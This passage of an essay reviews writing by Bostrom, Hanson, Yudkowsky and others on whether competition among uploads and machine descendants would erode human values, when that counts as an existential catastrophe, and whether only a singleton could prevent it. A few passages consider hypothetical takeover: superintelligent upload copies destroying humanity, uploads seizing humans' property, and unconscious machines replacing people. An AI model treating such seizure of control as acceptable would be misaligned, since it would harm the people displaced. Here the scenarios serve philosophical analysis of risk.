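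The objection works better for some values than for others. An altruist can postpone building happy worlds until the galaxy is settled and lose very little, because nearly all the time for enjoying them comes afterwards. Friendship and play are harder to set aside for a million years and then resume, at least for anything like a human mind. Postponing any value is worthwhile only if the competition ends. If agents can still attack one another after every star has an owner, the patient altruist must keep postponing, like the hobbyists Bostrom mentions who might survive a struggle only by suppressing their inclinations forever.

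So the objection probably refutes the claim that competition must remove everything we value. But it doesn't show that there will be many patient altruists when the competition begins, or that their values will stay the same until it ends.

### Why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton would do

If the objections fail and our descendants are heading for an evolutionary whimper, Bostrom sees two ways they could stop it. They could prevent agents who live only to grow from arising, or change the fitness function, which determines how fast each type of agent spreads.

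He calls prevention a non-starter. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. Preventing new ones from appearing might also require banning most experimentation and change, which would make society dismal.

Changing the fitness function is more promising, because laws and customs already influence who thrives. In the earlier example, a tax that cut the reinvestors' growth from 5 to 4.5 per cent would stop the hobbyists' share from falling. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, since agents who don't share our values may still do useful work. They might even enlarge the economy enough to leave hobbyists with more resources in total.

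But a country that taxes its most productive members grows more slowly. If its neighbours still grow at 5 per cent, the competition it stopped among its own citizens resumes between countries, and it eventually falls behind, collapses or repeals the tax. It might even repeal the tax early because it foresees this. Only a power with no outside rivals escapes this pressure, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. In 2002 he had said more cautiously that a singleton "may" be the only way.

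The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that a society that protects what we value becomes weaker, and that weaker societies eventually lose. Bostrom states the first half in a parenthesis, saying that favouring eudaemonic activities is incompatible with maximizing productivity. That follows if those activities use resources and add nothing to production, as he supposes for the sake of argument. It would be false if contented citizens worked better, or if a society could postpone most of its enjoyment in the way Christiano describes. The second half depends on warfare. If defending territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, a slower-growing society might lose its share of the universe and still keep its own land and way of life indefinitely.

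The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly. Nearly any arrangement that reliably stopped societies from undercutting one another would count, including a stable alliance of leading powers or a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. Read this way, the claim is that local action cannot work without some kind of global coordination, which is more plausible than the claim that we need a world state. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that which kinds of descendants prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

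Global coordination would not be enough, however. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) points out that a singleton might pursue goals that humans find pointless, or lose its original goals as it modified itself. He also reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton on Earth might still fear competition from aliens. It could then rush to build more powerful successors without checking that they shared its goals, and values would drift even without a rival on Earth.

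Bostrom does not recommend building a singleton now. He writes that even if a singleton were the only way to avoid an evolutionary whimper, which policies to support today would be a separate question, because a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Such an outcome would be a shriek under his 2002 classification.

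## 2004 to 2016: Which losses would make the change a catastrophe

Bostrom's argument for controlling evolution assumes that something worth protecting would otherwise disappear. His 2004 paper describes one future in which consciousness disappears and another in which everything except work disappears.

### Outsourcing and drudgery

Bostrom calls the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". It begins with ordinary uploads, at a time when neuroscientists are learning to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module for them. It can use a professional language module to put its thoughts into words better than it could itself. Later it hires an executive module to examine its goals and manage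 its affairs. An upload that insists on doing all this itself is like someone who knits their own cardigans, and it gradually loses out to competitors that outsource.

Bostrom's argument depends only on where these purchases could lead, which is a society richer and more intricate than ours that contains no being whose welfare matters morally. "In a sense, this would be an uninhabited society," he writes. He doesn't identify which purchase ends the upload's consciousness, and it may not end at any single one.

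He supports this verdict with examples of how we treat things larger and smaller than a mind. Companies and states are very complex, but most of us value them only for what they do for people, and we close down a company that benefits nobody without feeling that we have wronged it. We also do not think that a neurosurgeon harms anyone by removing the part of a brain that causes epilepsy, if the rest then works better. He thinks most of us would value an alien structure as complex as a human brain only if it could have conscious experiences.

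Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, so he thinks a world populated entirely by machines could be excellent. The Mindless Outsourcers are a catastrophe because they are not conscious, which leaves nobody to benefit from all the wealth. Unlike someone who values the human species for its own sake, Bostrom would not mourn a world of happy machines. He also rejects the idea that the winners deserve the resources because they are fitter. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the result good.

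Consciousness survives in his second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He suggests that much of the meaning of human life comes from enjoying things for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, philosophy, friendship, parenting and sport. In this future, competition has removed them all, leaving only drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output.

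Bostrom calls the first world valueless and the second "radically impoverished". He presents both as existential disasters, but the second is more open to dispute, because an existential catastrophe requires losing most of the value the future could have had. Whether the second world has lost that much depends on which of its missing properties mattered, and how much.

### Consciousness

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion as Bostrom about a world without consciousness. He imagines a mind with every human value except the value we place on subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He thinks a universe that nobody witnesses might as well not exist, although he admits that consciousness still confuses him and he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

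The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects that if uploads ever existed, a large majority would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He also thinks they wouldn't be conscious, in which case he calls this "a great outcome", because biological humans would be fabulously rich and the uploads would feel no more than paper does in a shredder. A reader who thinks uploads would be conscious could accept the rest of his forecast and regard it as one of the worst things that could happen.

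Caplan's future also differs from Bostrom's because it has conscious people in it, the humans who own everything. An economy staffed by unconscious workers is no catastrophe if it serves somebody. In Bostrom's future of Mindless Outsourcers, the owners have outsourced their own thinking too, so no conscious person is left to benefit.

Whether the loss of consciousness would be enough on its own to make the change a catastrophe depends on what makes a life go well. If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, an unconscious being can't have any welfare. But many philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want, and it isn't obvious that wanting something requires feeling anything. Others think that knowledge and achievement are good for whoever has them. Some of these philosophers add that only a conscious being can benefit, but they need a separate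 argument for that claim.

Bostrom's examples don't settle whether an unconscious system can have welfare. A company is a poor test because its desires are mostly those of the people in it, and a piece of epileptic brain tissue has no desires. A harder test would be an unconscious system that pursues a coherent plan for centuries, revises it as it learns, and succeeds. Most people would probably still say that nothing good had happened to the system, but less confidently than they would about a company. The loss of all consciousness is therefore the strongest candidate for a single loss that would be enough to make the change a catastrophe, though the case for it still depends on a disputed theory of welfare.

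The disappearance of consciousness would also be unusually hard to detect, because an economy of unconscious modules might go on producing reports of enjoyment. The disappearance of music, by contrast, would be easy to observe.

### Happiness and suffering

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2014), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, asks whether an average upload would suffer or enjoy its work. Bostrom warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves working constantly and never seeing their families again. How people feel during their working hours today is somewhat better evidence. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, adds that employers would probably choose people who like working, and that uploads would be free of injuries and some other current sources of misery. But it also raises the possibility that happiness might not make anyone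 work harder, in which case competition would not favor it.

We can't tell from any of this how uploads would feel, but we can still classify the possible outcomes case by case. If the average life contained more suffering than good, and trillions of beings lived such lives for as long as physics allows, the future would be worth less than painless extinction. In Greaves's terms, humanity would have lost more than everything it had to lose. On nearly any view, that would be an existential catastrophe, however much art or variety those beings also had.

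Lives that are only slightly good are harder to classify. If value is the sum of everyone's welfare, enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion because most of them are reluctant to accept it. Someone who accepts it could regard a crowded world of tired but mildly contented workers as a great success, while someone who cares about average welfare would regard the same world as a disaster.

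If the workers in All-Work-And-No-Fun are very happy, a hedonist has little to object to, except perhaps that their employers could have made them even happier. Anyone who still finds the scenario terrible must care about something besides happiness.

### Activities valued for their own sake

The enjoyable activities Bostrom lists are the obvious candidates for losses that would make the change a catastrophe. No single one seems essential. A civilization that gave up sport but kept the rest would hardly have lost most of its potential, and plenty of people already live well without sport. So the claim must be that losing all or nearly all of these activities would be catastrophic, but Bostrom doesn't say how many could be lost before that point.

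It is also unclear whose values determine whether someone counts as a eudaemonic agent. Suppose a worker loves improving the eighth decimal place and would do it unpaid. If her own attitude decides the matter, she is a eudaemonic agent and nothing is wrong with her world. If the activity must be one we would value after careful thought, she has been deprived of a good life without knowing it.

The second reading is closer to what Bostrom needs, since competition could presumably produce workers who love whatever is profitable. But it commits him to saying that a person can be wrong about what is worth enjoying. Many people believe this, and would not want their child to spend eighty ecstatic years counting blades of grass. Others would say the grass-counter's life seems bad because we imagine how bored we would be in her place, which is the kind of projection Bostrom warned against in 2014.

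The distinction between work and play is of limited help in deciding which losses matter, because his list includes scientific discovery, philosophy and parenting, which some people do as jobs. The work in his scenario is bad partly because it is drab. A world that contained only work might keep several of the activities he wants to protect if the work were interesting enough.

### Variety, and whether value is fragile

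Yudkowsky treats variety as essential. He imagines a mind with almost all of human morality but no sense of boredom, which finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that pursues the feelings humans enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover and helped a friend when it has done neither. Like the mind that makes discoveries nobody enjoys, each lacks one component of human value, and Yudkowsky judges the resulting futures almost worthless.

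Yudkowsky concludes that value is fragile, in that it has more than one component whose loss alone would destroy nearly all the value of the future. He adds that this isn't true of every component, so his argument doesn't imply that any departure from present human values is a catastrophe. He says he would be delighted by a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he doesn't think we would get one by leaving the future to itself, because only minds with values something like ours would bother to create it.

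Humans want novelty even when they have no use for it, and Yudkowsky sees nothing in competition that would favour that. One objection is that competition ought to preserve boredom, because creatures that never try anything new miss opportunities. Yudkowsky replies that efficient exploration stops when it is no longer useful. Someone who wanted only good lunches might try all thirty restaurants in town and then eat at the best one ten thousand times.

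Yudkowsky also points out that if a value disappears completely, nobody remains who wants to bring it back. This is a good reason to expect the loss to be permanent. It applies much less to a value that a small minority still holds, since they would want to revive it and might one day be able to.

Yudkowsky offers the post as a conclusion and says that its full defence relies on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. One good reply, *On the fragility of values*, distinguishes leaving something out of a set of values from adding something to it. Suppose an agent maximizes U + W, where U measures everything humans value and W measures something else, such as the number of paperclips. If W can never add more than one unit to the total, the agent will never sacrifice more than one unit of U for it. That loss is trivial if the best achievable world is worth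 a million units of U. The discussion there also includes the point that things can be plentiful without anyone maximizing them, as with the enormous amount of carbon dioxide the modern world produces.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more carefully, as the idea that even a small difference between two sets of values tends to matter a great deal once something optimizes for each of them to an extreme. Yudkowsky's mind that cannot get bored meets that condition, because it controls everything and pursues one goal without limit. A population of competing descendants might not meet it, since the galaxy would still contain a billion different routines if each of a billion lineages lost its taste for novelty and settled into its own.

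Selection can also be extreme optimization, but for spreading, and it could push all the lineages towards the same routine. It is at least as likely to remove a value as to add a harmless new one. So Yudkowsky's cases make it plausible that losing a single value could be catastrophic, but they don't show that moderate value drift usually would be.

How bad it would be to lose variety also depends on the theory of value. If a trillion minds relived the best hour anyone has ever had, forever and with no memory of the previous time, a strict hedonist should be thrilled. Most other people would feel that something had gone badly wrong. They would probably consider the loss of variety less bad than the loss of consciousness but worse than the loss of sport.

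### Moral agency and the ability to correct mistakes

An outsourcer who hires an executive module may stop managing its own life long before it gives up consciousness. Yudkowsky's short description of a good future includes "freely choosing" alongside learning and discovery. Bostrom objects to a ban on experiment and change partly because he finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself, and he cites Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are comfortable and sedated.

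One argument for moral agency is that it is part of a good life. A being that could never ask whether it ought to live differently would lack something important, even if it was happy. Losing that ability is plausibly a harm, but it is hard to claim that the loss would remove most of the future's value if affection, beauty and happiness all survived, since young children have little moral agency and their lives are far from worthless.

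The ability to correct mistakes matters mainly because even a dreadful civilization can still recover if its members can recognize what is wrong and change it, whereas without that ability it is stuck with whatever it has. Bostrom prefers a singleton that allows novelty and can step in later if something goes wrong, which would let it discover better ways to live without having to get everything right beforehand.

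To change for the better, people need some standard of what counts as better, and Yudkowsky argues that ours exists only in human brains. Descendants who had lost that standard could still revise their plans skillfully, but they would correct the wrong things. The capacity to change for the better therefore requires more than intelligence. It must include some of the original values or a disposition to find good ones. Losing this capacity makes other losses permanent, but by itself it would be a catastrophe only in a world that was already going badly or later would. Later writers on gradual disempowerment took up the separate question of whether biological humans in particular must stay in control.

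### The hard case: *The Age of Em*

In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, consciousness has disappeared entirely. The future Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* (2016) is harder to judge, because its inhabitants lose almost nothing completely. "Em" is his word for an upload. In the book, uploads arrive within about a century, and because employers can copy the best workers as often as they like, wages fall to roughly what it costs to run the hardware. Uploads live mostly in virtual reality and spend most of their time working. Most are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. Biological humans live on their investments in comfortable retirement at the edge of this society.

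Hanson thinks this would be less grim than it sounds. Poor uploads need not be hungry, sick, dirty or in pain. They would have excellent entertainment when they got time off, and poverty wouldn't be humiliating because nearly everyone would be poor. He asks readers who dislike the prospect to first consider it from the point of view of the people living in it.

The scenario as it stands can't be an existential catastrophe, because the whole era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, although the fastest uploads experience it as thousands of years. Hanson says he can tell us little about what follows. In the abstract of *Choices*, his chapter on whether the era would be good or bad, he notes that people who care mainly about the very distant future would judge it by its influence on later ages, a topic he leaves aside. To test which losses would make the scenario a catastrophe, we have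 to suppose that this way of life continues forever.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, concedes that a utilitarian would struggle to object to a world where everyone happily works eighteen hours a day because employers copied people who enjoy doing so. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has ample food and full employment. He says his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are his and he wants to defend them. He is especially impatient with people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to believe. He thinks they are imagining values slightly more progressive than their own, and would be horrified by a future that violated their own values.

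Alexander also expects things to get worse. Employers could suppress workers' sexual desire, give them a permanent dose of something like a stimulant, and take control of the part of the mind that produces pleasure. Workers would then never think, or want to think, about anything except the task. He places this near the end of a spectrum that runs from the present to an "Ascended Economy", in which companies run by algorithms sell to other companies run by algorithms, with no humans involved. He takes that idea from the writer Nick Land. He sees almost no interesting difference between the drugged uploads and the algorithms, and he isn't sure what it would mean for such uploads to be conscious, since they wouldn't be doing anything interesting with their consciousness.

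That last remark combines two losses that are better kept apart. A drugged upload in constant bliss is conscious, and a hedonist would value its life highly. Alexander partly concedes this when he compares the result to a universe filled with pure pleasure. The upload has lost the ability to care or think about anything but its bliss, and his real claim is that this loss alone makes the remaining consciousness nearly worthless.

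Hanson's reply in *Alexander on Age of Em* is partly about value. He accuses Alexander of seeing no worth in people who concentrate on their work, and observes that Alexander himself writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job. Hanson argues that since we admire workaholics, we should also admire uploads who resemble them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only leisure matters. It is a weaker defense of the drugged uploads, because a workaholic can still fall in love, change careers or question whether the work was worth it.

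The rest of Hanson's reply is about what competition would favour. He argues that breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form useful relationships, so an employer who removed all this would get a worse worker. He claims this only about the early years, where he may well be right, and he says it is reasonable to worry about long-term losses. But if these things survive only because they are useful, we can't learn from their survival how bad it would be to lose them.

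In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and motivate them with pain. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive are not working under torture. Caplan responds that those people are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built the bomb quickly even though they couldn't. Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and still found no support for the idea that all uploads would be slaves. But the economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought some of Hanson's statements about the history were wrong.

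Hanson compares docility without torture to the period from about 1820 to 1850, when men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. That is 61 to 67 per cent of their waking time, assuming eight hours of sleep a night. They were still recognizably human, and they fell in love and sang songs. If the whole future had been like the 1840s, it would have been a terrible waste, but it would still have had some value.

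### None, less, or a smaller share

Hanson's uploads have less leisure than we do, but there are far more of them, so total leisure could rise even as leisure per person fell. If 8 billion people each have five hours of leisure a day, they have 40 billion hours in total. A trillion uploads with twelve minutes each would have 200 billion hours, five times as much.

Compared with today, then, total leisure has increased but average leisure has collapsed. Bostrom compares a future with what was achievable, which gives a third answer. If the same economy could have given every upload four hours of leisure, the total could have been 4,000 billion hours, and 95 per cent of that is missing. If leisure were the only good thing in life, this loss would pass the 90 per cent threshold that Greaves suggests. Since it isn't, the loss is smaller, and how much smaller depends on what the uploads' working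 hours are worth, which Hanson and Alexander disagree about.

The copying tricks in the book make even "less" difficult to measure. Alexander describes an employer who keeps one upload permanently on holiday, makes a thousand copies of it every morning, works them all for a day and deletes them. Each worker remembers a life of nearly constant vacation, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the uploads are at work, and none of the thousand will ever have another day off. How much leisure they have depends on whether we count the holidays they remember or only the time they live through as separate people. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that only feels it has helped a friend suggests that memories are not enough, although in this case the upload they were copied from did take the holidays.

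In Hanson's world, biological humans keep their families, hobbies and long lunches but become a tiny fraction of the population. Caplan thinks it is silly to call them marginalized when they own most of the economy. Their falling share indicates lost potential only if the rest of the world has little value and could have had more. It is harmless in this respect if the uploads also live well, or if unconscious workers create wealth that would not otherwise exist. Bostrom makes the second point about robots that own property but feel nothing.

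Humans could also lose their small share entirely. Caplan calculates that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance in a single calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass. If the uploads are conscious and their lives are good, most of the value of the future would survive such a seizure, however horrible it was for the victims. But if they are not conscious, the seizure would take the only part of the world that had any value.

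## 2013: Survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the revised classes

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* dropped the names bang, crunch, shriek and whimper and sorted existential risks into four new classes. The evolutionary whimper was no longer a single category. The paper also redefined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and ...".

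The words "premature" and "desirable" are new in the 2013 definition. Extinction is not premature if the civilization has already achieved most of what it could. A civilization also loses nothing desirable if it loses only its potential for cruelty.

Later in the paper, he words the second half differently, as a permanent and drastic failure to realize that potential. Most disasters fit both wordings, but one kind of value erosion may fit only the later one. Suppose a galaxy of uploads does nothing but work. They have the knowledge, technology and freedom to bring back friendship and music, but none of them ever wants to. Arguably they still have the potential for a good future, though they will never realize it. Since value erosion often works by changing what people want, the later wording fits it better.

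Bostrom's revised grid still fits such futures awkwardly. He replaces the 2002 terms "global" and "terminal" with "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all future generations) and "crushing" (causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life). Descendants whose values have shifted might enjoy a higher quality of life than anyone alive today, so their future is crushing only compared with what could have existed instead.

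### The four classes

The new definitions replace posthumanity with technological maturity, which means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization need not have built every possible device, as long as it could do so quickly.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | None |
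| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unconsummated realization, ephemeral realization |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, which later developments permanently ruin | None |

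In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's main example is a world where unconscious machines replace biological intelligence. He adds that there might instead be far less consciousness than was possible, or plenty of low-quality consciousness. There might even be vast numbers of very happy minds with some other crucial ingredient missing. The contented workers in his 2004 paper could fit this description, but he doesn't say what the ingredient might be.

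The cause of the unconscious machines also changed. In the 2013 example people build the machines in the wrong way, whereas in 2004 competition drove uploads to outsource their minds piece by piece. Unconsummated realization is defined by its result, so it includes both a single design mistake and centuries of competition, and we could not tell from its probability how much of the risk came from each.

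Bostrom explicitly includes competition under ephemeral realization, in which humanity uses its mature technology well at first but cannot keep doing so. His examples include undesirable evolutionary and economic competition among a large population of machine intelligences, and a space-colonization race like the one Hanson modelled. He also mentions war between major powers, though he thinks it would probably end eventually through treaty or conquest.

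Selection can also cause harm before technological maturity. A note on unrecovered collapse describes a scenario in which the human gene pool irreversibly degenerates, which closely resembles the 2002 crunch in which humanity becomes more fertile and less intelligent.

### The same process with a different verdict

Bostrom cites *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) on competition among machine intelligences. The paper presents an early version of the ideas in *The Age of Em*. As in the later book, copying drives wages down, and the copies of one willing upload could make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

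Investors would speed up the selection of values by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people's copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. Over many generations, selection would favour whatever values produced the highest long-term financial return. Uploads who were too shy or too reckless about copying themselves would lose out. Spending on "frills" that did not pay for themselves in productivity would disappear. Even raising children would be a poor investment, since a copied adult can start work at once.

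Hanson thinks all this could make almost everyone better off, because total wealth would rise. Each copy would be poorer, but he regards their decision to multiply as evidence that they prefer many poor copies to a single rich one. He recommends developing the technology sooner, and tells people who don't want copies of themselves to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

Bostrom cites the same process as one that might degrade humanity's long-term potential. He and Hanson differ partly in the time scale they consider, since Hanson finds it hard to project beyond the era of uploads. But even if they agreed on every prediction, they could still disagree about whether the result was a flawed realization.

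### Why coordination decides the class

In a typical ephemeral realization, humanity reaches technological maturity with divisions that are bound to split it into competing factions. Bostrom suggests that reuniting the factions might be impossible, and that the process of reaching maturity might have been the last and best chance to form a singleton. Bostrom (2005) had pointed out in *What is a Singleton?* that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

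Suppose humanity reaches technological maturity in 2300 and everyone lives well, but a million years later machines that care only about copying themselves own everything. If the powers of 2300 had no way to restrain one another, so that this outcome was inevitable, the future was an ephemeral realization from the start. If they could restrain one another but lost that ability through an unlikely accident, it was a case of subsequent ruination. The history in between could look almost the same in both cases.

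Even a million good years could be what Bostrom calls a "flash of value". He thinks a civilization expanding from Earth would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually control, so after a million years nearly everything it might do would still lie ahead. By the same reasoning, a civilization that spent its first few million years on nothing but growth would not be a flawed realization if it later used its resources well. He also considers whether it might be best to postpone consumption until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would need less energy.

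He says that in practice we need not worry about subsequent ruination, because we can affect what happens after technological maturity only by influencing whether and how humanity gets there. He also thinks the risk might be extremely low after a sound start. A disaster on one planet could not kill people on many others, fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a superintelligent civilization would be better at anticipating dangers.

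He argues that if reaching maturity without a singleton condemns a civilization to decline, then any civilization that has avoided a flawed realization must be able to solve global coordination problems, and it can use the same ability against later dangers. In that case, value erosion would rarely count as subsequent ruination, because a civilization that left competition uncontrolled would already have had a flawed realization.

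Bostrom thinks the main danger after a sound start might be hostile outsiders, such as extraterrestrials or whoever is running our world if it is a computer simulation. In 2002, alien conquest and the erosion of values through evolution both counted as whimpers. They now belong to different classes, and Bostrom still wants people today to worry about the class that includes the erosion of values, which they might be able to prevent.

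The division works less well if coordination at maturity is shaky. Suppose a treaty restrains competition among all the major powers in 2300 but has a 40 per cent chance of eventually collapsing. Such a civilization isn't doomed, as an ephemeral realization is supposed to be, but its prospects aren't clearly good either. If the treaty collapsed, the outcome would be hard to classify. It would be a mistake to call it subsequent ruination and stop worrying, since negotiating a better treaty before 2300 might have prevented it.

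Successful coordination can also lock in a bad future. Bostrom noted in 2005 that when one state goes bad, other states may overtake it, and its people can emigrate or follow a better example abroad. A bad singleton has no other states around it to make this possible. He also allowed that a singleton could form simply because all advanced cultures came to share the same values. If competition had produced those values, our descendants might coordinate perfectly to pursue something worthless. That would be an unconsummated realization, unless they had used their technology well at first.

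### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. In a note, he suggests that "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chooses the broad definition because he sees no reason to think that membership of a biological species corresponds to what we have reason to value. He argues that it might be very desirable for our descendants to change so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

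Under this stipulation, evolved humans and uploads count as humanity whatever they care about, because both come from Earth and can do science. Humanity therefore avoids extinction as long as they survive, but their future may still not be a good one. If competition left them with nothing but drudgery, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe without going extinct.

AI systems that replace us are a harder case because someone might deny that they are alive, though Bostrom apparently wouldn't. He writes that a civilization of superintelligent machines could count as technologically mature, and he puts the unconscious machines in a class where humanity survives long enough to reach maturity. On the most natural reading, then, "humanity" can include unconscious machines.

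A reader who thinks that unconscious machines aren't life would classify this future as the extinction of humanity. If the machines replaced us before technological maturity, this reader could call it an existential catastrophe without judging its value. Requiring sentience as well as intelligence, which Greaves considers, would have the same effect.

Killing every living human would not necessarily count as human extinction in Bostrom's sense. Torres imagines that the first uploaded mind belongs to a religious extremist, and that its copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonize the cosmos and live happily from then on. Torres raised this case against the 2002 definition, but it poses the same problem for the 2013 one. Intelligent life from Earth survives and reaches maturity, so the outcome is an existential catastrophe only if it is a flawed realization. Whether it is depends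 on how much value the extremists' civilization has.

The killings would hardly affect the answer if we added up the value of lives, as Bostrom does in his main argument. His most conservative estimate of humanity's potential, which leaves out space colonization and software minds, is 10^16 lives. Eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of that. Most people would want a name for the killing of everyone alive that doesn't depend on what the killers do afterwards, and "human extinction" is the obvious one.

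Bostrom does not keep strictly to his definition of humanity. He discusses whether a new intelligent species might evolve to replace an extinct humanity in the billion years or so before the Sun overheats the Earth, although by his definition that species would be humanity too. He warns that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but is not sufficient for one, so the new species might not have enough of the qualities we have reason to value. The same reasoning applies to our own descendants, who could remain intelligent but lose those qualities.

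### Descriptive and normative criteria

Bostrom points out that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, while those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative, meaning they depend on a judgment about what is good. A realization is "dismally" flawed if it achieves only a small part of the value that was otherwise possible, and measuring wealth or population cannot establish that.

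This asymmetry has some odd results. Every premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, even those that are relatively benign according to some theories of value, because Bostrom doesn't make badness part of the definition. If a billion people at a time lived contentedly on Earth, with roughly today's technology, until the planet became uninhabitable a billion years from now, that would still be permanent stagnation. By contrast, a galaxy full of joyless uploads counts as a catastrophe only if we first judge that joy, or something else they lack, made up most of the value they could have had.

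Moral reasons still explain why stagnation is on the list. The contented people would add up to about 10^16 lives, whereas Bostrom's lower estimate for software minds spread through space is equivalent to 10^52. For anyone who adds up the value of lives, nearly all the potential value would be lost. Someone who rejects adding lives up this way might find nothing wrong with the contented world, but it would still count as stagnation because the test is technological. That fits poorly with the main definition, which refers to *desirable* development.

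So it is easier to deny that value drift is an existential catastrophe than to deny that premature extinction is one. Premature extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, even for someone who thinks it would be harmless, but a person who finds a drifted future desirable can deny that it is a catastrophe without changing the meaning of the term.

Bostrom compares existential risk to concepts such as democracy. We don't need a moral judgment to see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but we may need one to classify some governments. Where a moral judgment is necessary, he thinks it is sometimes easy. Almost everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology sat unused. The victims in that case are much like us and want what we would want, but he expects more disagreement about futures that transform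 human nature, which include most of those that competition might produce.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

He settles these disagreements by an "ethically warranted" assignment of value, not by anyone's preferences. Under this standard, competition doesn't necessarily make a future bad, and neither we nor our descendants can make a future good by approving of it. He says that if a fully reliable genie offered humanity any future it wished for, we would still face a potentially serious existential risk, because we might all agree on a future that only looked like the best one.

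Bostrom treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. An empty cave is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Similarly, an event might reduce biodiversity without affecting humans or any other beings that matter morally. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake but sure that losing it would not be good, you have some reason to prevent the loss. He concludes that a situation can be an existential risk even when we know exactly what will happen, provided we can reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. This is true even if nothing about the situation is in fact bad.

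On this view, someone who was certain that a galaxy without music was coming, and who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that this would be a catastrophe, would already face a very large existential risk, without anyone having to prove that it would be one.

But the biodiversity example is easier than most cases of value drift, because its event has no possible benefits. Changed descendants might live far better lives than ours, as Bostrom says. A policy that stopped them from changing might therefore cause the loss it was meant to prevent. In such cases, uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer the present. We would have to compare the risk of change with the risk of preventing it, and Bostrom leaves open exactly how to take fundamental moral uncertainty into account.

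Since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, he suggests keeping our options open by preserving, and ideally improving, our ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He wants humanity to become wiser, better coordinated and more capable without corrupting its values, and if possible while improving them.

Competition could produce descendants who met every condition except the one about values. Bostrom's advice is meant for people who aren't yet sure what is valuable, so they may find it hard to tell corrupted values from improved ones. How a value disappeared may still provide some evidence. If people gave it up after centuries of open argument, perhaps they were right to, but if it disappeared because everyone who held it went bankrupt, we have learned nothing about whether it was worth keeping.

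## 2014 to 2020: Undesired dystopias and "value erosion"

Bostrom's 2013 classes depend on how well a civilization turns out and how technologically advanced it becomes. They leave open whether the people living in that civilization want it to continue. Other writers paid more attention to that question and described competition as a trap that its participants would leave if they could.

An influential version is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), named after an ancient god of child sacrifice. It describes what Alexander calls multipolar traps, in which several parties compete for something, such as profit or military power, and one discovers that it can get more by sacrificing something else it cares about. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, nobody is further ahead than before, and everyone has lost what they sacrificed.

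His ten examples include arms races, governments that cut taxes to attract business, the spread of farming, and cancer. Not all of them fit the idea of a trap that its participants want to leave, since cancer cells have no desires and the first farmers may have been glad of their crops. The idea fits best when all the participants can see a better alternative but can't reach it.

### A society that everyone hates

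One of Alexander's examples is an imaginary society with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must join in killing that person. A citizen who refuses to help with a killing has broken the second rule and must be killed too. The system lasts even though every citizen hates it.

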